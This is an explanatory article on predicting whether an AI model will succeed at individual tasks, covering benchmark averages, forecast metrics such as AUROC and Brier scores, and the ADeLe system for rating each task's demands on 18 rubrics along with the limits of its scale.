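# Measuring AI Abilities by the Difficulty of Individual Tasks

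## Why an average score does not predict the next task

Developers and outside testers measure AI models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a rule for marking each answer. The result is usually a single number, the share of tasks the model got right. Task-level prediction uses the same test results to estimate how likely a model is to succeed at the particular task someone is about to give it. Most of the tools come from psychometrics, the science of testing people, but the practical need is newer. People now use general-purpose models for work that no benchmark closely resembles, and a user who knows only a model's average score has little basis for deciding whether to trust it with a particular task.

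An *instance* is one task or question given to a model; psychometricians call it an item. The *subject model* is the AI model whose success somebody is measuring or predicting. Its *aggregate score* is the share of a benchmark's instances that it gets right. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, has an aggregate score of 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that anybody who predicts from this average alone has to give the model the same 79.8% chance on a very easy problem from the contest as on a very hard one.

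### One score, two models

Suppose two models take a benchmark with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. The last column shows what each model would score on a different benchmark, with 10 easy questions and 90 hard ones, if its success rate on each kind stayed the same.

| | Easy (of 50) | Hard (of 50) | Score | Score with 10 easy, 90 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 | 70% | 46% |
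| Model B | 35 | 35 | 70% | 70% |

Models A and B both score 70% on the original benchmark. Users can expect A to answer an easy question correctly, whereas B gets three in ten easy questions wrong. B is more likely than A to answer a hard question correctly, though neither model is reliable on those.

Model A itself is identical in the last two columns. Its score fell by 24 points because the mix of questions changed. *Performance*, then, is a fact about a model and a set of tasks taken together. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the average as

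$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\, \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

where $\pi$ is the system, $M$ the set of problems, $\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$ the result to expect from the system on problem $\mu$, and $p(\mu)$ the weight of that problem. The weights come from whoever built the test. Hernández-Orallo notes that researchers often pick the problems on which they test their own method, and that this can tilt the weights so far that the "average" is really a best case.

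*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing the same program only on light-skinned faces would have raised its accuracy.

Testers infer a model's *ability*, which is the level of difficulty, or of demand on some skill, at which the model succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues put Meta's Llama-3.1-405B at 4.3 on a scale of how much natural-science knowledge a question requires. The model had answered 62% of about 3,800 such questions correctly. If testers repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, its average score would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level would not change, and neither would the estimate of 4.3.

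This works only if the difficulty scale is sensible and the model's failures follow it. Model B's failures are unrelated to difficulty, so there is no level at which it starts to fail, and an "ability" computed for it on this scale would be meaningless.

A bigger benchmark would not solve this problem. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network of government AI institutes, uses the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for its average on similar questions. Ten thousand questions would narrow that interval to less than a percentage point either side, but a user would know no more about whether the model will get a particular question right.

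*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST (2026), separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, but both are averages. It also splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency when a model answers the same question again. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of problems, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, results varied more from question to question, and repeated attempts at one question tended to agree. On the logic problems, repeated attempts agreed less often. A forecaster who can tell the harder table questions from the easier ones can therefore use that to predict results, but the logic results depend more on chance.

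### The prediction problem

Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, state the problem in general form. A user $u$ gives an instance $i$ to a system $s$, and the outcome has some validity $V$, which may stand for correctness, safety, cost or anything else that people can measure afterwards. The task is to estimate the probability of $V$ from $i$, $s$ and $u$. With one typical user, and with success or failure as the only outcomes, this becomes

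$$\hat p(i,s) \approx P(\text{success} \mid \text{instance } i,\ \text{model } s).$$

The predictor uses features of the instance, such as its subject, length or rated difficulty, and features of the model, such as its past results, size or estimated abilities. It only has to predict whether the model's output will be good enough, not the output itself.

This problem also requires an estimate before the model runs. Checking an answer afterwards, as content filters do, is usually easier, but by then the user has paid for the run, and in some settings an unsafe output is already a problem. A model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigns to its words, is available only by running it.

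How predictable a model is depends on who is predicting and with what. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average validity of 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on how thick the fog is. Two more need both facts. The last two show no pattern that a simple formula in those features would catch. The paper defines unpredictability as the lowest expected penalty that any predictor in a chosen family can reach:

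$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat p(i,s),\, v)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of predictors that a given budget of data and computing allows, $v$ is the actual outcome, and $S$ is a penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A better feature or a larger budget can make an unpredictable model predictable. Model B's failures may depend on something other than difficulty, like those of the car that fails in fog.

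Predictability is not enough by itself, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. Users want a model that succeeds often and whose failures they can anticipate, but a model can have one of these qualities without the other. In a contest for agents in a simulated animal-testing arena, an entrant called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much harder to predict. Which is preferable depends on how much harm an unexpected failure would do.

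The example with models A and B also greatly simplified the problem by labeling the questions "easy" and "hard" in advance. Human labels may not reflect how difficult a question is for a model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that the question writers had assigned and the difficulty for 22 language models. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites work on other tests in which human estimates of difficulty tracked the success of GPT and LLaMA models well. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the labels NIST compared cover a narrow range, from hard undergraduate to expert questions. Even where the estimates were informative, people used them poorly when they had to spot wrong answers.

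Researchers have three main ways to do better than a casual label:

- They can write rubrics, rate what each instance demands, and compare the ratings with the model's abilities.
- They can estimate difficulty from a table of many models' right and wrong answers, using the statistics of item response theory (IRT).
- They can train a second model, an *assessor*, on records of past successes and failures.

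The methods also combine. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, feed rubric ratings into an assessor.

### How to judge a predictor

Take a predictor that has made four forecasts about a subject model.

| Predicted chance of success | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | success | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | failure | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | success | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | failure | 0.04 |

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In this example, two successes and two failures make four pairs. The success at 0.9 ranks above both failures, and the success at 0.5 ranks above the failure at 0.2 but not the one at 0.6. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

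The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. In this example it is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.165. Lower is better, and always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Because the differences are squared, the best forecast is the true probability of success. If a model succeeds 70% of the time on some kind of instance, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25. No forecast has an expected score below 0.21, because the remaining error is due to chance. A Brier score should therefore be reported with a baseline, because a score of 0.21 could come from a crude predictor or from the best one possible.

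*Calibration* is agreement between forecasts and frequencies. Among all the instances to which a calibrated predictor gives 0.8, the model succeeds on about 80%. To measure the error, testers sort forecasts into bins and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $N$ the total number, $\bar p_b$ the mean forecast in the bin and $\bar y_b$ the observed success rate there. ECE is short for expected calibration error. Suppose a predictor gives 0.9 to 100 instances, of which 80 succeed, and 0.3 to another 100, of which 30 succeed. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05.

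Forecasts can rank tasks well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving the four forecasts in the table, to 0.45, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1, keeps their order, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But the average forecast is now 0.275 for a model that succeeded half the time, and the Brier score worsens from 0.165 to 0.241. Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice when they compared two assessors across 15 language models. The assessor that used rubric ratings had an average AUROC of 0.839 and a calibration error of 0.011. The one they built by fine-tuning a language model on the question text had an almost identical AUROC, 0.840, but a calibration error of 0.043. Either would do for deciding which answers to check first, but a rule such as "use the model only above a 95% chance of success" needs forecasts that match how often the model succeeds.

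A predictor can also be well calibrated but useless for telling which questions a model will answer correctly. Model A answers 70% of the original benchmark's questions correctly, so forecasting 0.7 for every question gives a calibration error of zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the Brier score is 0.21. Using the difficulty labels to forecast 1.0 for easy questions and 0.4 for hard ones keeps the calibration error at zero, raises the AUROC to 0.86 and lowers the Brier score to 0.12. For model B, the same labels don't improve the forecasts, so the AUROC stays at 0.5 and the Brier score at 0.21.

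*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports a test of how much task features improve forecasts in a real contest, the animal-arena contest, in which agents had to reach rewards. Forecasting from the average success rate of all agents gave a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own average improved it to 0.176. A model that also had the features of each task reached 0.148, and one with only three of them (the size of the reward, its distance and its position) reached 0.154. Most of the improvement came from knowing the agent's average, so an average is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but adding task features made the forecasts more accurate.

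### New instances, new task types, new models

A predictor earns its keep on cases it has not seen, and there are different ways for a case to be new.

The mildest case, which researchers call in-distribution, is a new instance of a familiar kind, such as another algebra problem when the training records are full of algebra. Zhou and colleagues tested this case on 16,108 instances. They split the instances into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

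Success is harder to predict on new types of task, and researchers call tests of this out-of-distribution. Zhou and colleagues ran two such tests, holding out entire tasks from a pool of 63 in one and entire benchmarks from a pool of 20 in the other. Users whose work resembles none of the benchmarks always face this problem. The constant forecast of 0.7 for model A fails even if only the mix of easy and hard questions changes. On the benchmark with 90 hard questions, A succeeds 46% of the time, so the forecast is 24 points too high. The forecasts of 1.0 for easy questions and 0.4 for hard ones still hold, provided that the new hard questions are hard in the same way as the old ones. If the old ones needed specialist knowledge and the new ones are just very long, the 0.4 may be wrong too. Predictors can also rely on accidental patterns in their training data. Burnell and colleagues describe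 an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses and ships but relied on backgrounds and watermarks. An assessor trained on question text can learn a similar shortcut, for example by learning which benchmark a question comes from rather than what makes it difficult.

When a new model replaces an old one, all the records concern the old model, and the new one may fail on different tasks even if its average is higher. In Zhou and colleagues' method, each model being tested gets its own predictor, so somebody has to run the new model on the rated instances before forecasting anything about it. New models and new task types can also arrive together.

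A good AUROC in one of these settings is weak evidence of a good AUROC in the others. Many evaluations split a dataset at random, so they test only new instances from the same dataset. This is the easiest setting and often the least like the one a user faces.

### Where the idea came from

Testing by average made sense for specialised systems, because what people want to know about a chess program is how well it plays chess. Hernández-Orallo suggested that such tests measure the designers more than the machine, and that the team behind Deep Blue, with a powerful computer, beat Kasparov. The 2014 lecture text argued that general systems need a different kind of test. The journal version, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2017), has a subtitle that proposes moving from "task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement". Testers would describe what a system can do, including on problems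 it has never met. Few AI systems at the time were general enough to make this change urgent. The ADeLe Team, the group around Zhou and colleagues, argued in a 2026 overview that language models have now made it urgent, because an average is a fair guide only when a system is used under the same conditions as it was tested.

Ability-oriented testing needs results for individual instances, which hardly anybody published in 2023. Burnell and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, cited an analysis in *Science* that year which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They asked researchers to break scores down by features of the problems, to design benchmarks that deliberately vary those features, and to release every system's result on every instance, along with information about the instance. They acknowledged that researchers hold back because cleaning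 and documenting the data is work that earns little reward, and because others might find flaws in the system or publish first. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2023, proposed making the forecasting of success and safety its own research field.

The call for data has had limited effect. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) observes that every benchmark run produces instance-level results, which testers routinely discard once they have the average. Its archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, so the obstacle to releasing such data is mostly habit and coordination. The missing data also limits other research. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a common scale for models from average scores because they had no instance-level results for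 many of the benchmarks they wanted to include. They acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight in their calculation, although the underlying answers would be the same.

Evaluators have reasons to keep some test data private. The AAIMES Network advises them to withhold questions about weapons or cyberattacks, along with a large share of ordinary test sets, because published questions end up in the training data of later models. These reasons apply more to the text of the questions than to the marks. Researchers can still estimate difficulty from a table of many models' right and wrong answers, without seeing the questions. Rating what a question demands requires reading it, so the people who hold a secret test would have to rate its questions and publish the levels themselves.

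## Rating what each task demands

Rating a task means reading it and recording how much of each ability it requires. This section covers ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a system that Zhou and colleagues released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. ADeLe gives each task a *demand level* on each of 18 written rubrics, and these levels form the task's *demand profile*. A rater needs only the text of the task, so a new task can have a profile before any model has attempted it.

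### The rubrics

Each rubric describes one kind of demand and six levels of it: none (0), very low (1), low (2), intermediate (3), high (4) and very high (5+). Three example tasks illustrate each level.

| Group | What the rubrics cover |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11 rubrics) | Attention and search; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
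| Knowledge (5 rubrics) | Everyday life; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; formal sciences such as mathematics; applied sciences such as medicine and law |
| Other sources of difficulty (2 rubrics) | Atypicality (how unusual the task is); volume (how long it takes) |

Zhou and colleagues adapted the ability rubrics from an earlier set that recorded only whether a task needed an ability. They left out abilities that don't apply to text, such as hearing, and split some of the others. For example, they made comprehension and expression separate rubrics because some tasks require understanding a text but not writing one. They added the knowledge rubrics because someone who reasons well can still fail a chemistry question if they don't know enough chemistry.

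A task can demand a lot of one ability and little of another. In the Sally–Anne test from psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this test might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Cs are Ds might be level 4 for logic and level 0 for modelling other minds.

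Two rubrics count as distinct if somebody could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. In real benchmarks, levels on different rubrics often rise together. The rubric for learning and abstraction, for example, has correlations above 0.8 with two others. This may only be because benchmark authors seldom write questions that isolate one ability, but it makes it harder to tell from the data which demand caused a failure.

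### Rating one question

Human raters took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 instances on a single rubric. ADeLe contains 289,944 levels (16,108 instances times 18 rubrics), so one person would need roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce them all. Zhou and colleagues gave the job to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The procedure for one question is:

1. Put one complete rubric and the question into a prompt.
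2. Tell GPT-4o to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5.
3. Repeat this with each of the other 17 rubrics.
4. Add an *unguessability* score, the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong. According to the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, a program computes this from the number of answer options.

In one question in the collection, a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long is enlarged to a width of 10 cm, and the test-taker has to choose the new length from ten options. GPT-4o and human raters both rated the question at level 2 for knowledge of formal sciences, according to the supplement to the *Nature* paper by Zhou and colleagues. None of GPT-4o's other 17 levels for the question is higher. Some should be 0, because the question doesn't require working out anyone's beliefs, for instance. With ten options, a guess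 fails 90% of the time, so the unguessability score is 90. GPT-4o also answered the question correctly.

The supplement has more examples of this kind. Each row below shows the level on the rubric where the question is most demanding.

| Question | Rubric | Humans | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the length of an enlarged picture | Formal sciences | 2 | 2 | Right |
| Which post did an Estonian politician hold after foreign minister? | Everyday knowledge | 3 | 3 | Wrong |
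| Does a polynomial exist that picks out the non-square numbers? | Quantitative reasoning | 5 | 5 | Wrong |
| What follows if denying gossip only spreads it? | Modelling other minds | 5 | 5 | Right |
| What are the results of fertilization? | Applied sciences | 0 | 4 | Right |
| How large is the force on a ball circling inside a cone? | Knowing what one knows | 2 | 4 | Wrong |

Raters thought the polynomial question very demanding, and the model failed it, as the method predicts. The model's failure on the politician question, which was rated moderately demanding, is more surprising, but the question itself may be faulty. The short biography supplied with it gives no dates for the foreign ministry, so the text alone does not show which post came next. Demand ratings cannot predict failures caused by a faulty question or answer key.

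Zhou and colleagues tried to remove such questions. They chose 20 benchmarks, containing 63 tasks, mostly from papers at the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences of 2024. Each benchmark had to be hard enough that models of GPT-4's level scored below 75%, and its answers had to be easy to mark automatically. Multiple-choice questions needed at least four options. They took up to 500 instances from each task, 21,996 in total, and quality filters reduced this to 16,108. Deciding what to cut was difficult. A researcher checked 50 instances whose answer keys GPT-4o had labelled surely inaccurate, and agreed in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and could not tell in 62%.

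### Memorised, bundled and guessable questions

A model can succeed without the ability a question is supposed to test, or fail despite having it. Atypicality, volume and unguessability are meant to separate these effects from the other demands.

*Atypicality* rates how unlikely a question is to appear in textbooks, tests or websites. A low level means it probably does appear there. Published questions end up in training data, so a model may recall an answer, and testers who don't allow for this will overestimate its reasoning. The rater judges atypicality from the question alone, and the level is the same for every model, so it cannot show that a question was in one model's training data but not another's.

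The *volume* rubric rates the logarithm of the time that a fully competent person would need to read and complete the task. Benchmark authors often raise difficulty by bundling several items into one exercise that counts as correct only if every item is. Suppose that a model gets 95% of simple additions right and its errors are independent. It will pass an exercise of ten additions about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). The exercise is much harder than one addition, but it requires no more skill with numbers. Without a separate rating for volume, testers would conclude that the model is worse at arithmetic than it is.

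*Unguessability* measures how hard it is to answer a question correctly by guessing. A model that knows the answers to 40% of a set of questions and guesses the rest would score 40% if the questions were open-ended, 46% if they had ten options and 55% if they had four. A question's unguessability is 75 if it has four options, 90 if it has ten and 100 if nobody could guess the answer. Counting options can overstate unguessability, since a four-option question with three absurd options is easy to guess but is still rated 75.

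When Zhou and colleagues used the profiles to train predictors of success, unguessability was the first or second most useful input for all three model families they tested. Atypicality and volume correlate strongly with other demands, so they are harder to separate from the rest. Unusual questions tend to require more reasoning, so the ratings only partly show whether a model failed because a question was unfamiliar or because it was difficult.

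### How far raters agree

Five of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's ratings by comparing them with a consensus of their own. For each rubric they took 50 instances, with at least three from every level, and three of the five rated each instance independently. They met to discuss every case in which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote.

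The measure of agreement is an index called $r_{WG}$:

$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma_E^2}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the ratings that one instance received, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance expected if raters picked levels at random, which is about 2.92 for six levels. Ratings of 2, 3 and 3 give an index of 0.89, and ratings of 2, 3 and 4 give 0.66. Researchers usually count 0.7 or more as good agreement.

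Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before their meeting, and GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, in both the preprint and the *Nature* supplement. The preprint's text once calls the 0.86 a Spearman correlation, which would measure whether GPT-4o ranked the instances in the same order as the humans, but the tables in both versions give it as $r_{WG}$. The difference matters because $r_{WG}$ can be high even if the raters hardly distinguish between instances. If a rubric is irrelevant to most questions, two raters who both write 0 most of the time will agree very well. More than half of the instances in the sample for modelling other minds got a 0 from both the humans and GPT-4o.

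GPT-4o's higher agreement score (0.86 against 0.83) doesn't mean that it rates better than people, because the 0.83 measures how well individuals agreed with one another, while the 0.86 measures how well GPT-4o agreed with a consensus reached after discussion had removed many slips. The human raters agreed least about knowledge of the social sciences (0.70) and applied sciences (0.73). They blamed their disagreements on misread terms, tiredness, cultural differences and questions beyond their expertise. All five raters had also helped to write the paper, so the test does not show how well outsiders would apply the rubrics.

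The ratings do not depend much on using GPT-4o. Agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Zhou and colleagues also shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate the questions again. Agreement between the new and old ratings averaged 0.92, but it was only 0.74 for everyday knowledge, even though the order of the options does not affect how much knowledge a question requires.

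GPT-4o is also one of the models that the ratings help to assess, so the same weakness could affect both its ratings and its answers. It might, for instance, rate a question as easy because it misunderstands it, and then answer it wrongly for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues looked for a link between GPT-4o's disagreements with the humans and its own wrong answers, and found an average correlation of −0.06. The correlations for individual rubrics ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, but each rubric had so few instances that much of this variation could be chance. The supplement prints five examples in which GPT-4o's rating differed from the humans' by two or more levels, and GPT-4o's was higher in all five.

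### Agreement is not accuracy

Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong about what makes a question hard. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) compares language models' ratings with difficulties estimated from real students' answers. The 1,031 multiple-choice questions came from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, whose examiners publish these estimates. Ten models rated each question from 1 to 10, using up to eight prompts.

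The models rated difficulty poorly. The best rank correlation between a model's ratings and the official difficulties was 0.37, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o reached 0.32. Every model also rated the questions as easier than students found them. Most models' ratings were too low by about one point, GPT-4o's by 1.8 and OpenAI's o3's by about three. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a typical error of 1.19 points, smaller than any model's. Adding a constant to a model's ratings corrects much of the underestimation but does not improve the ranking. Brant and colleagues conclude that language models can help to screen questions but should not make the final decision on difficulty.

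This result is weaker evidence against ADeLe than it seems. The official difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.19, the same as the typical error from always guessing the average, so most of the exam's questions lie close together on a ten-point scale, and ranking them is harder than telling level 1 from level 5. The models also worked from English translations, with diagrams turned into text. And they rated how hard each question would be for students overall, whereas ADeLe's raters compare the question with a written description of one demand at a time.

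Some evidence suggests that breaking difficulty down in this way helps. In the Brazilian study, GPT-4o ranked questions best when the prompt made it first consider criteria such as background knowledge and the number of reasoning steps. Zhou and colleagues replaced the 18 rubrics with a single GPT-4o rating of each instance's difficulty. Predictors trained on that rating had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.84 for predictors trained on the full profiles.

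A more direct test is whether models fail more often at higher levels. For each rubric, Zhou and colleagues kept only the instances on which no other rubric had a higher level. Success fell as the level rose on 17 of the 18 rubrics, and the correlation was stronger than 0.25 on 14 of them. The exception was spatial reasoning, which few of the benchmarks test. So the levels are related to something that makes questions hard for language models, though the Brazilian results suggest that a model's rating is a poor guide to what students find hard.

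### What the ratings show about benchmarks

Once every question in a benchmark has a profile, anyone can compare the abilities the benchmark requires with its stated purpose. Zhou and colleagues look for two faults. A benchmark lacks *specificity* if its questions also make heavy demands on abilities other than the one under test, because a model may fail for lack of those other abilities. It lacks *sensitivity* if its questions cover only a narrow range of levels, because it cannot distinguish between models that are all above or all below that range.

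The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to test logical reasoning, but its questions also place considerable demands on almost every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A low score could therefore come from weak logic, missing knowledge or poor reading. The reasoning part of LiveBench, which is meant to test logic and spatial reasoning, has the same fault.

Several benchmarks about time, including TimeQA, TimeDial and TempReason, cover a narrow range of levels. TimeQA and TimeDial also have low demands throughout, as do the questions from the GRE and GMAT, two American admissions tests for graduate study. A model could improve a lot without its score on such a benchmark changing much. MMLU-Pro, a large collection of questions from 14 subject areas, covers a wide range of levels on many rubrics, but its average score therefore mixes many abilities.

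Some of these findings rest on limited evidence. The collection has only 29 instances from LiveBench's language section, which Zhou and colleagues describe as narrow, and 56 from its reasoning section. None of the 18 rubrics covers reasoning about time, so the ratings can show that the time benchmarks make narrow demands on logic or reading, but they cannot directly measure how hard the reasoning about time is.

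For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also rated twelve widely cited "reasoning" benchmarks, to settle an argument about whether language models can reason. One 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got nearly everything right on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but did badly on the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Depending on which result is cited, the model looks like a strong reasoner or a hopeless one. The profiles show that the benchmarks require different amounts of reasoning. Many of the twelve rarely reach the upper levels of the reasoning rubrics, and their questions are often harder because they are longer or more unusual. Zhou and colleagues argue that the useful question is how much reasoning a model can manage and at what level it starts to fail.

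The collection has gaps because of how Zhou and colleagues chose it. They excluded tasks with long answers because these are hard to mark automatically, so few questions require much verbal expression. Most benchmarks have nothing above level 0 on modelling other minds or on spatial reasoning. MMLU-Pro supplies about a third of the instances. Anyone who wants to predict how a model will handle a delicate negotiation or a long piece of writing will find few comparable tasks in the collection.

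### Whether the levels form a scale

Zhou and colleagues want the levels to work like lengths in metres, with a true zero and meaningful ratios, so that level 6 is twice level 3. They also want each level to mean the same on every rubric. For both reasons, they tied the levels to the share of people who could answer a question. The knowledge levels correspond roughly to primary, middle and high school, undergraduate and graduate education. From education statistics, they estimated that about one person in $10^{\,l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, or one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. They used this as a rule of thumb when writing the other rubrics.

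They also give a more formal version. A question's level is the lowest $l$ for which at least 95% of random groups of $10^l$ people would include someone who solves it. (In the preprint they assign the highest such level, but they must mean the lowest, since larger groups are always more likely to include a solver.) Level 3 then covers questions that between about 0.3% and 3% of people can solve, which fits the one-in-a-hundred rule.

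But nobody measured these success rates before assigning levels, and some levels are hard to reconcile with them. In the question about gossip, a celebrity can either stay silent, in which case people believe the rumours, or deny them, which spreads them further. The test-taker has to pick which of four statements must then be true. The human raters and GPT-4o both put this at level 5 for modelling other minds. That level implies that only one person in ten thousand could solve it, which is hard to believe, and one in four would get it right by guessing.

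The claim about ratios has a mathematical problem too. Zhou and colleagues interpret doubling a level as halving the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Under this rule, a model with log-odds of 2 at level 2 (an 88% chance of success) would have log-odds of 1 at level 4 (73%) and 0.5 at level 8 (62%). Its chance of success would stay above 50% however hard the questions became. But the method defines a model's ability as the level at which its success rate is 50%, so the halving rule cannot describe the curves used to calculate abilities.

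Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to anchor the levels to actual human results. They collected questions with known success rates from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, from a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR, from the UK Biobank health study and from an AI benchmark that people had also taken. A language model rated the questions with ADeLe's rubrics. The test-takers were mostly schoolchildren or volunteers, so the researchers also gave language models a description of each group, its success rate and the question, and had them estimate what share $p$ of the whole world's population would succeed. They converted this into a difficulty

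$$L = -\log_B p$$

where $B$ is the factor by which the share of successful people falls with each level. If ADeLe's rule of thumb is right, $B$ should be about 10 on every rubric.

| Rubrics | Fitted $B$ | Fall in the share who succeed over three levels |
|---|---|---|
| *ADeLe's assumption* | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| Volume | 32 | about 33,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | about 4,900-fold |
| Metacognition (three rubrics) | 6.7 | about 300-fold |
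| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130-fold |
| Comprehension and expression; spatial reasoning | about 1 | almost none |

If these figures are right, a level on one rubric is not equivalent to the same level on another. Romero and colleagues consider the knowledge and metacognition rubrics well calibrated. That seems generous, because over three levels the knowledge figure differs from the assumed one by a factor of more than seven. A $B$ of about 1 is a more serious problem, because it means that questions with higher comprehension levels were no harder for people. Questions with higher levels on modelling other minds even came out easier, probably because there were too few of them.

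The world success rates are estimates by language models, and there are no true figures to check them against. The researchers instead tested whether the models could predict the results of a whole sample from those of one group within it, such as its younger members. On ICAR, the predictions were typically off by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for reusing the smaller group's success rate. On TIMSS, which students in many countries take, the models' predictions had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, while the smaller groups' own rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so the models' adjustments made the ranking worse. Estimating success rates for all of humanity from those of some schoolchildren is a much bigger step than either test. Brant and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt changed models' difficulty ratings only slightly and inconsistently,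 though their prompts contained far less information about the students.

How much this matters depends on how the levels are used. Zhou and colleagues train random forests on the profiles as predictors. These split instances at thresholds, so they require only the order of the levels within each rubric. Ability profiles also require levels to be comparable across rubrics, because building them involves picking out the instances where one demand is at least as high as all the others. Claims that a model is twice as able as another, or stronger in logic than in attention relative to people, require a calibration that does not yet exist.

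The scale also puts everything above level 5 into a single category, 5+, and the collection has few such instances for most abilities. GPT-4o rated 1,390 instances 5+ for applied-science knowledge and 699 for natural-science knowledge, but only 19 for attention, 13 for modelling other minds and one for verbal expression. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the collection correctly and still often succeeded at the top level. Models have improved a great deal since, so more of their failures now fall in the 5+ category, where very hard and extremely hard questions get the same rating. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, running from 5 to 10+, for questions rated 5+ on the existing ones. Old ratings would stay valid, but the new rubrics would require enough questions at those levels and raters able to judge them.

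The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had experts judge AI's progress on nine five-level scales for its 2025 AI Capability Indicators. The scales cover abilities such as language, problem solving and social interaction, and the top level is reserved for AI that matches people. Such scales can include vision and robotics, which ADeLe's text-only rubrics leave out, and they don't depend on which benchmarks exist. But the experts rate the state of AI as a whole, not individual tasks, so a user cannot compare a task with a model's abilities to predict whether the model will succeed.

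## Reading a model's abilities from its successes and failures

A demand profile describes a task, so to predict whether a model will succeed at it, testers also need the model's abilities on the same scales. They run the model on tasks that already have profiles and look for the demand level at which it starts to fail. The procedure that Zhou and colleagues developed for ADeLe uses only the model's own results, so the estimated abilities don't depend on which other models are tested, whereas abilities estimated with IRT are relative to the other models in the data.

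### From answers to an ability

A tester who wants to measure a model's natural-science knowledge cannot simply sort questions by their natural-science level, because the model might fail a question that needs little science but difficult logic. Questions that require only science would avoid this problem, but benchmarks contain very few of them. Testing every combination of levels is also impossible, since 19 dimensions with six levels each would require $6^{19}$ questions, about 600 trillion.

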